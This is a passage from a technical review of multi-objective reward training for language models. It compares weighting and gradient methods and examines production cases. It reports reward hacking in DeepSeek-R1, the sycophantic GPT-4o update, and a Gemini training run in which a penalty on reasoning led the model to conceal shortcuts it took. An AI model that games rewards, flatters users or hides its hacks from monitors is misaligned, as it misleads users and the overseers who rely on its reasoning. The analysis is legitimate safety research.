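The next table shows how the accuracy target affected runs on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, averaged over three seeds. The drop is peak accuracy minus final accuracy.

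| Accuracy target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 116 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 0.352 | 0.158 | 108 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 189 |

The highest target helped most. Accuracy began to fall only after about step 100, instead of step 30 with equal weights. However, responses were longer, and the brevity score was 0.859 instead of 0.959. Accuracy also remained well below the 0.535 reached by training on accuracy alone.

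However, this is weak support for covariance as a diagnosis. Accuracy's covariance normally ranged from 0.05 to 0.16, and targets within that range did not help. With targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so the program raised accuracy's weight at every step. A target of 0.40 is practically out of reach. The covariance of a 0/1 reward with an advantage of unit variance cannot exceed the reward's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 and much lower if the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails the others. So in the runs where COVER worked, it acted as a schedule that steadily increased the weight on accuracy. A run that followed the same schedule without measuring covariance would probably have done about as well, but Lu and Jiang did not try one on MATH-500.

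Lu and Jiang did try something similar on IFEval, fixing each weight at its average value under COVER. Instruction following was 0.676 with fixed weights and 0.714 with COVER, and they take this as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. The evidence for this is weak, because the standard deviations across seeds were about 0.02, and ordinary equal weights scored 0.693 with a standard deviation of 0.039.

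The gain on MATH-500 is also uncertain. It comes from the best of six targets, and with three seeds the 0.048 difference in the drop is only a little more than twice its standard error. A more striking result, a drop of only 0.04 on the same model, comes from a single run. Lu and Jiang's listed settings for COVER appear to include an accuracy target of 0.15, which did slightly worse than equal weights over three seeds.

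#### Where the signal misleads

On the other datasets, COVER made mistakes because it raises an objective's weight when covariance is low. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, until harmlessness had about 71% of the total weight despite having no room to improve. On GSM8K, it raised the weight on accuracy on 77% of steps, although accuracy had levelled off near its maximum. Neither mistake did much harm, but both happened because a low covariance can mean either that an objective needs more weight or that it has little room left to improve.

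On XSum, the alarm was correct, but increasing the weight on coverage did not help. Coverage fell by nearly half within ten steps, when its share of the weight had risen only from 33% to 35%. The share eventually reached 68%, yet coverage ended at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under equal weights. Extra weight on coverage does little if the model no longer samples any summaries with good coverage, because the update has nothing to reinforce.

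COVER did better on MBPP, where the decline was gradual. It reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but it also lowered the brevity score from 0.864 to 0.720.

The best target also differed between models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 reduced the average drop by step 210 from 0.357 to 0.187, while a target of 0.40, which worked best for the smaller model, increased it to 0.493. With GRPO instead of REINFORCE, COVER performed about the same as equal weights on all three small models.

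### Projection and rebalancing

Fang and colleagues report much larger gains from acting on gradients directly. Their method, ORPG, applies PCGrad's projection when the cosine between two objectives' gradients is negative. For mathematics, where correctness has priority over length, the projection is one-sided. It removes the part of the length gradient that opposes correctness and leaves the correctness gradient unchanged.

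If the cosine is positive, PCGrad would simply add the gradients, and the longer one would dominate the sum. ORPG rebalances them. Write $n_i$ for the length of $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the unit vector in its direction. The method first forms a reference vector $b$ along $\sqrt{n_1}\,u_1+\sqrt{n_2}\,u_2$, in which the lengths are less unequal, and scales $b$ to the length of the plain sum. It then computes

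$$z=(1-\alpha)\,(g_1+g_2)+\alpha\,b,\qquad \alpha=\tfrac14\cos(g_1,g_2),$$

and scales $z$ to that same length. The more closely the gradients agree, the more they are rebalanced.

The table gives test scores, averaged over three runs, for the full method, for versions that lack one or both parts, and for GDPO, which does not compute separate gradients.

| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mathematics accuracy | Length in mathematics (tokens) |
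|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.589 | 6.904 | 66.7% | 2,554 |
| Rebalancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 | 65.5% | 2,457 |
| Projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 | 66.2% | 2,448 |
| Plain sum of gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 | 66.0% | 2,400 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 | 59.3% | 1,392 |

#### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Nearly all of the improvement over the plain sum came from rebalancing, which raised helpfulness by 0.37 and harmlessness by 0.16. Adding projection contributed another 0.03 and 0.05. The projection-only version never had a conflict to remove, so its small lead over the plain sum is noise. CAGrad, also designed for conflicting gradients, scored slightly below the plain sum on both objectives. These experiments are therefore poor evidence that opposed gradient directions limited the model's performance. They suggest that unequal gradient *lengths* did, much as unequal reward scales did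 in the translation experiments of Ichihara and colleagues.

Rebalancing also changes the weights, though possibly only slightly. If one gradient is four times as long as the other and their cosine is 0.66, close to the average early in training, the rule is equivalent to changing the weights from 50:50 to about 47:53. Such a mild adjustment has a surprisingly large effect. Halving the strength of the rebalancing still gave 73% of the gain in helpfulness, and doubling it gave slightly less gain than the default strength. Fang and colleagues tested the plain sum only with equal weights. Testing it with a few other fixed weights would show whether a constant adjustment is enough.

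There are two further reasons for caution. The reward models that scored the test responses were also used to train the policies, so some of the gain may come from learning what those particular models score highly. The full method's scores also vary very little between runs. On the 512 Alpaca test prompts, average helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.002 across three runs. Independent sampling alone would cause more variation than that unless a typical response's score changed by less than 0.05 when the model answered the same prompt again. Either the trained policies had become almost deterministic, or the reported deviations understate the differences between training runs.

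#### Correct answers at lower cost

On mathematics, even the plain sum beats GDPO by almost seven points, so the cause of ORPG's lead must lie in something that all four of its versions share. One candidate is how they reward length. A response earns the length reward if it has at most 4,000 tokens, but ORPG compares this reward only among *correct* responses, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. The outside methods used the same two rewards without this restriction, so they could reinforce short wrong answers.

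The comparison also depends on the length limit. With up to 8,192 tokens per response, the full method was about one point more accurate than the untrained model and used 19% fewer tokens. With only 2,048 tokens, it solved 47% of problems, compared with 52% for GDPO, which had learned to write much shorter solutions. On a measure that combines accuracy and length across three limits, projection alone scored slightly higher than the full method (0.527 to 0.523). Rebalancing alone lowered accuracy a little, so its large benefit for helpfulness and harmlessness did not carry over to this pair of objectives.

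### More conflict, larger gains: evidence from robots

The best evidence that removing conflict helps comes from robotics rather than language models. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to walk, reach and handle objects. A robot's reward often has ten or more terms. Some describe the task, such as moving at the right speed, while others are regularizers, such as penalties for excessive torque. Their method, GCR-PPO, estimates a separate advantage and gradient for each term. When a regularizer's gradient opposes a task gradient, GCR-PPO projects out the conflicting part of the regularizer's gradient and leaves the task gradient unchanged. In other conflicts, it projects both gradients, as PCGrad does.

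GCR-PPO raised the final reward by an average of 4.6% over PPO, the standard algorithm for these robots, across 13 benchmark tasks with ten seeds each. Munn and colleagues also counted the pairs of reward terms with opposed gradients, which few of the language model studies do. Tasks with more conflicts showed larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.74, as one would expect if conflict were the problem.

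The detailed results weaken the case somewhat. Two humanoid tasks account for most of the average improvement, and the other 11 tasks improved by only 0.6%. Rewards with more terms also tend to have more conflicting pairs, so the method might help with complicated rewards for a reason other than conflict. Munn and colleagues varied the added objectives in two further tasks and found no significant correlation between conflict and improvement within either one.

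Their tests of the method's parts are more revealing:

| Version | 13 benchmark tasks | Two tasks with added objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Separate value estimates, no projection | +2.1% | −12% |
| Symmetric projection | +4.8% | −17% |
| Projection with priority for the task | +4.6% | +41% |

Nearly half of the gain on the benchmark tasks came without projection. On the tasks with added objectives, removing conflicts symmetrically was worse than leaving them alone, and projection helped only when the algorithm was given information about which rewards should take priority. Gradient conflict may therefore be a real problem, but removing it may not be enough, because the algorithm must still select which rewards to improve less.

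### Methods for helpfulness and safety

Li and colleagues designed GAPO to correct MGDA's bias towards short gradients. It divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the shortest weighted average. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with PPO, using one learned reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The two objectives conflict in their scores, since training on helpfulness alone raised helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF from 2.3 to 9.5 but lowered harmlessness from 1.8 to −11.8. GAPO with division by length reached 7.5 for helpfulness and 7.9 for harmlessness, compared with 7.3 and 5.9 for unmodified MGDA.

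With two objectives, though, this version does not respond to conflict. The shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length always gives each a weight of one half, whatever the angle between them. GAPO therefore just adds the normalized gradients, and its lead over MGDA is another case in which balancing lengths helped. To save memory, Li and colleagues used only the gradients of the model's last layer, so the lengths may not represent the whole network. Their results are single values without error bars. But evaluation by an outside judge, GPT-4o, confirmed that the version with division by length performed well on both objectives, a check that ORPG's results lack.

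*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) modifies CAGrad instead. CAGrad starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and searches within a limited distance of it for the update that most helps whichever objective would improve least. According to the paper, this correction can go too far towards an objective the user cares little about. The paper's method, RACO, caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user chose. For example, if the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad's correction uses 0.3 and 0.7, RACO reduces the 0.7 to 0.2. After rescaling, the correction's weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

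Chen and colleagues report that RACO achieves better trade-offs than existing methods in summarization and safety, on models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. However, they trained on fixed preference pairs, so these results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, where the covariances and gradients change as the model's own responses do. Their convergence theorem shows that any point where RACO settles is a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, so plain training with the same fixed weights could settle there too. Any advantage over plain training must therefore come from reaching a better stationary point or reaching one faster.

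### Would fixed weights do as well?

Researchers in multi-task learning raised this objection in 2022. Kurin and colleagues found that adding the tasks' losses together matched more elaborate methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning, as long as the usual regularization was applied. They suggested that the elaborate methods had worked mostly as regularizers. Derrick Xin and colleagues trained networks on vision and translation tasks with many different fixed weightings of the task losses, and found that gradient-altering methods gave no better trade-offs than well-chosen fixed weightings. Earlier comparisons had often used a poorly tuned baseline.

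Later evidence from language models mostly supports this for methods that target conflict. MGDA and Nash-MTL did not prevent interference on the Qwen2.5 models, and fixed weights matched or beat MGDA on IFEval. The robot results fit the same pattern. GCR-PPO gained little on most of the benchmark tasks, whose rewards had already been extensively tuned for PPO. Its largest gain, 80%, was on a running task with newly added rewards that nobody had tuned this way.

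Dynamic reward weighting is a milder alternative because it only adjusts the weights during training. Lu and colleagues reported that it reached better trade-offs than fixed weights, and in fewer steps. Lu and Jiang's three-seed comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base shows no such advantage. Final accuracy was 0.361 with dynamic weighting and 0.359 with equal weights, and the drops from the peak were 0.135 and 0.141. On IFEval, the two methods differed by at most 0.014 on any objective. This is less surprising because the influence score is meant to raise the *sum* of the objectives, so it does not protect an objective that falls while the others rise by more.

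The evidence on balancing gradient lengths is more favourable, but nobody has compared the method with a thorough search over fixed weights. Li and colleagues came closest, training a preference-weighted version of GAPO, which normalizes gradients, and an ordinary weighted sum of rewards at four weight settings each. GAPO usually did better at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, while the ordinary sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Normalization changes what a given weight means, so a weight of 0.4 in one method may correspond to 0.3 in the other. Four settings are too few to show whether the ordinary sum could have reached the same balance as GAPO at some weight in between.

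## Reports from the training of production models

Most of the experiments so far used small models and rewards that researchers chose for study. Companies that train models for public use combine more rewards, train for longer and publish much less. Several have still disclosed that one reward changed what another achieved, or changed behaviour that no reward measured. They support this with test scores, training curves and retrospective judgement, but give no gradient cosines or reward covariances. In two cases they also compared runs with and without the reward in question, which is much better evidence than an explanation after the fact.

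### DeepSeek's language reward

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, on two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a third reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

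DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward by training a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward, whereas the model increasingly mixed languages during training without it. Mathematics scores were comparable, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The two runs differ in one reward, so this comparison serves the same purpose as Lu and Jiang's single-reward controls. The result may not hold for R1 itself, which has about 660 billion parameters. DeepSeek also mentions no repeat runs, so the slight difference in coding scores could be due to chance.

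If the loss is real, group normalization may have contributed to it. When every rollout for a problem is correct and properly tagged, only the language reward still varies, so GRPO would keep pushing the model towards tiny gains in that reward. Coding might suffer more than mathematics because Chinese reasoning about a program usually includes English keywords and names, which the reward may count as foreign words.

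The same paper also reports that performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell during training as the helpfulness score rose. That score came from a learned reward model applied to general questions. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited flaws in the reward. It responded by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement learning stage. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on language because there was no matching run without the helpfulness reward.

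DeepSeek could not have detected this by computing a covariance from the training logs. In R1's second stage, mathematics, coding and logic problems earn rule-based rewards, while each general question earns either a helpfulness or a safety reward, so no rollout has a score for both helpfulness and correctness. To detect it, DeepSeek would have had to score coding answers with the helpfulness model as well, or compare the gradients from the two kinds of prompt.

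### Length penalties

The accuracy reward halved the length of responses in Lu and Jiang's runs, but in large reasoning models it has had the opposite effect. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer although no reward asked for length. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the same growth and says that it improved performance. Because long reasoning is expensive, Moonshot added a length reward. For a response of length $\ell$, in a group whose shortest and longest responses have lengths $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$, it computes

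$$\lambda=0.5-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}.$$

A correct response earns $\lambda$, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. A wrong response earns $\lambda$ if $\lambda$ is negative and zero otherwise, so a wrong guess earns nothing for being short.

In preliminary experiments, this reward sometimes slowed early training, so Moonshot trained without it at first and then switched it on at constant strength. The report calls this a gradual warm-up, but it describes only these two phases. The report gives no scores for the slowdown and doesn't compare runs with and without the delay.

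The formula suggests how a slowdown could happen. Let $w$ be the weight on the length reward. A correct response scores at least $1-0.5w$ and a wrong one at most 0, so for any $w$ below 2, accuracy cannot have a negative covariance with the combined score, but the covariance can shrink. With $w=1$, if the correct responses are the longest in their group and the wrong ones are in the shorter half of the range, the gap between their scores is 0.5, compared with 1 without the length reward, and accuracy rises half as fast under the covariance law. If the correct responses are the shortest and the wrong ones the longest, the gap is 2 and accuracy rises twice as fast. A model that is starting to learn to solve problems by reasoning at length is probably closer to the first case.

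The covariance law suits this algorithm unusually well because each round of Moonshot's training fits the network to the current policy multiplied by an exponential of the reward, which is the idealized step from which the law follows. Moonshot could have checked in its logs whether correct responses really were longer early in training, but the report does not give that correlation.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a length penalty that is milder on hard problems. The team trained a 15-billion-parameter open model at the software company ServiceNow on mathematics, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and function calling. The standard penalty is zero until a response comes near the 16,000-token limit, then grows linearly to 1 at the limit. A correct answer that finishes just before the limit therefore earns about 0, no more than a short wrong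 one. For correct responses only, the team multiplies this deduction by the share of rollouts that solved the problem. If one rollout in eight is correct, the same answer earns about 0.875.

With the modified penalty, the final model's reasoning was 30% to 50% shorter than the starting model's, and its scores improved on four benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding. So a model of this size can become both briefer and more accurate. However, a comparison with the starting model cannot show how accurate the model would have become with the standard penalty or with no length penalty.

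*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), a research paper rather than a developer's report, tracked the correlation between response length and correctness. Early in training, shorter responses were more often correct, but this relation then weakened towards zero. The opposite pattern would explain Moonshot's slowdown, so a delayed length penalty may suit some models and not others. The paper also tried three strengths of length penalty. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster but lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

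### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the change partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also pushed the model towards sycophancy directly.

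A reward can lose influence without conflicting with another reward. The next table applies Ichihara and colleagues' formula to a primary reward with a standard deviation of 1 and an added second reward. All the numbers are invented.

| Standard deviation of the new reward | Correlation with the primary reward | Primary reward's correlation with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| No new reward | | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
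| 1 | −0.3 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | +0.3 | 0.64 |

The primary reward has less influence in the last row, where the two rewards agree, than in the second row, where they are unrelated. OpenAI's description fits every row except the first. OpenAI did not publish the weights or the spread of the two rewards, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the ratings opposed the primary reward or diluted it.

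Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but their effects could have raised sycophancy simply by adding up. The covariance law applies to any property of responses that can be scored, even one that earns no reward, and when the combined score is a weighted sum, the contributions of the rewards add. Suppose the covariance of sycophancy with the combined score is −0.10 at first, and three candidate changes would each add 0.04. Any one of them would bring the covariance to −0.06, so sycophancy would still decline, but all three together would bring it to +0.02, and sycophancy would rise. OpenAI often tests changes separately before combining them, which would miss this problem unless the tests also measured how much each change raised the covariance.

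OpenAI's release checks could not have measured sycophancy, because they included no specific test for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI does not describe a training run that left out only the user ratings. The account is therefore good evidence that the combined update changed behaviour in a way users noticed, but much weaker evidence of how much the new reward contributed.

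### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

In October 2026, Google disclosed that a reward had nearly the opposite of its intended effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. A model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

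Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was not part of any production model, so these figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

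The 61% overstates how much the model concealed. If hacking rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have left about 46 of them unmentioned, up from 11, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The word count probably also reflects how much the model wrote about each hack.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, but weaker evidence that it increased hacking, since the reward for completing tasks could have done that by itself.

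The same pattern appears in an invented example where a shortcut gets more reward than an honest attempt and the penalty applies only if the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

| Response | Probability | Task reward | Penalty | Combined score | Change per unit of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.025 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.40 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.020 |
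| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.045 |

After a small idealized step, the average task reward is higher and the average penalty smaller, as the covariance law predicts, because both rewards have a positive covariance with the combined score. But shortcuts become more common, and the model mentions fewer of them. Comparing the two rewards' gradients would not reveal the problem either, because neither reward measures what the developer cares about. As with sycophancy, someone would have to score the unwanted behaviour separately, and here the score could not depend on the model's own account of what it did.

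### Unpublished runs and missing measurements

These cases cannot show how often rewards interfere in production training. Developers have a reason to explain a failure that users noticed or a reward whose drawbacks they had to justify, but little reason to write about two rewards that caused no trouble together. They also discard many bad combinations before the final run. Pardinas and colleagues tried several mixtures of their five task types, kept the one that did best on validation problems, and then chose the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy across all five. Accuracy on one task could have peaked well before that checkpoint without affecting the choice.

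Pardinas and colleagues report one measurement that other developers could easily copy, the share of completed rollouts that comes from each task. Tasks that finish quickly supply more rollouts than intended, which changes the balance between objectives even if the reward weights stay fixed. In the first logged period, function calling supplied 20.5% of completed rollouts against a target of 10%, and logic puzzles supplied 5.7% against a target of 15%. A developer who saw logic scores lag behind might suspect a conflict with the other tasks when the model was getting too little practice on logic. They corrected the imbalance by sampling under-represented tasks more often, and by step 250 the average deviation from the targets was below 0.03 percentage points. They did not train a matching model without the correction, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

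Ordinary production logs may be least useful for KL divergence, because the reference policy can change during training. DeepSeek replaced its reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which would reset the measured divergence 25 times before the end of R1-Zero's 10,400-step run. Moonshot uses the current policy as the reference in every round. In both cases the KL term measures only movement since the reference was last updated, so measuring the total distance from the starting model requires a separate calculation with saved checkpoints.

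Gradients might be easier to interpret in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, where DeepSeek set the clipping parameter to 10. Clipping therefore dropped a token only when its advantage was positive and its probability ratio had risen above 11. The update was probably close to the unclipped one, much as in the runs where Lu and colleagues raised the clipping limits to keep the objectives' gradients additive. DeepSeek chose the value for a different reason, which was that a lower one cut too many tokens from the gradient and hurt performance.
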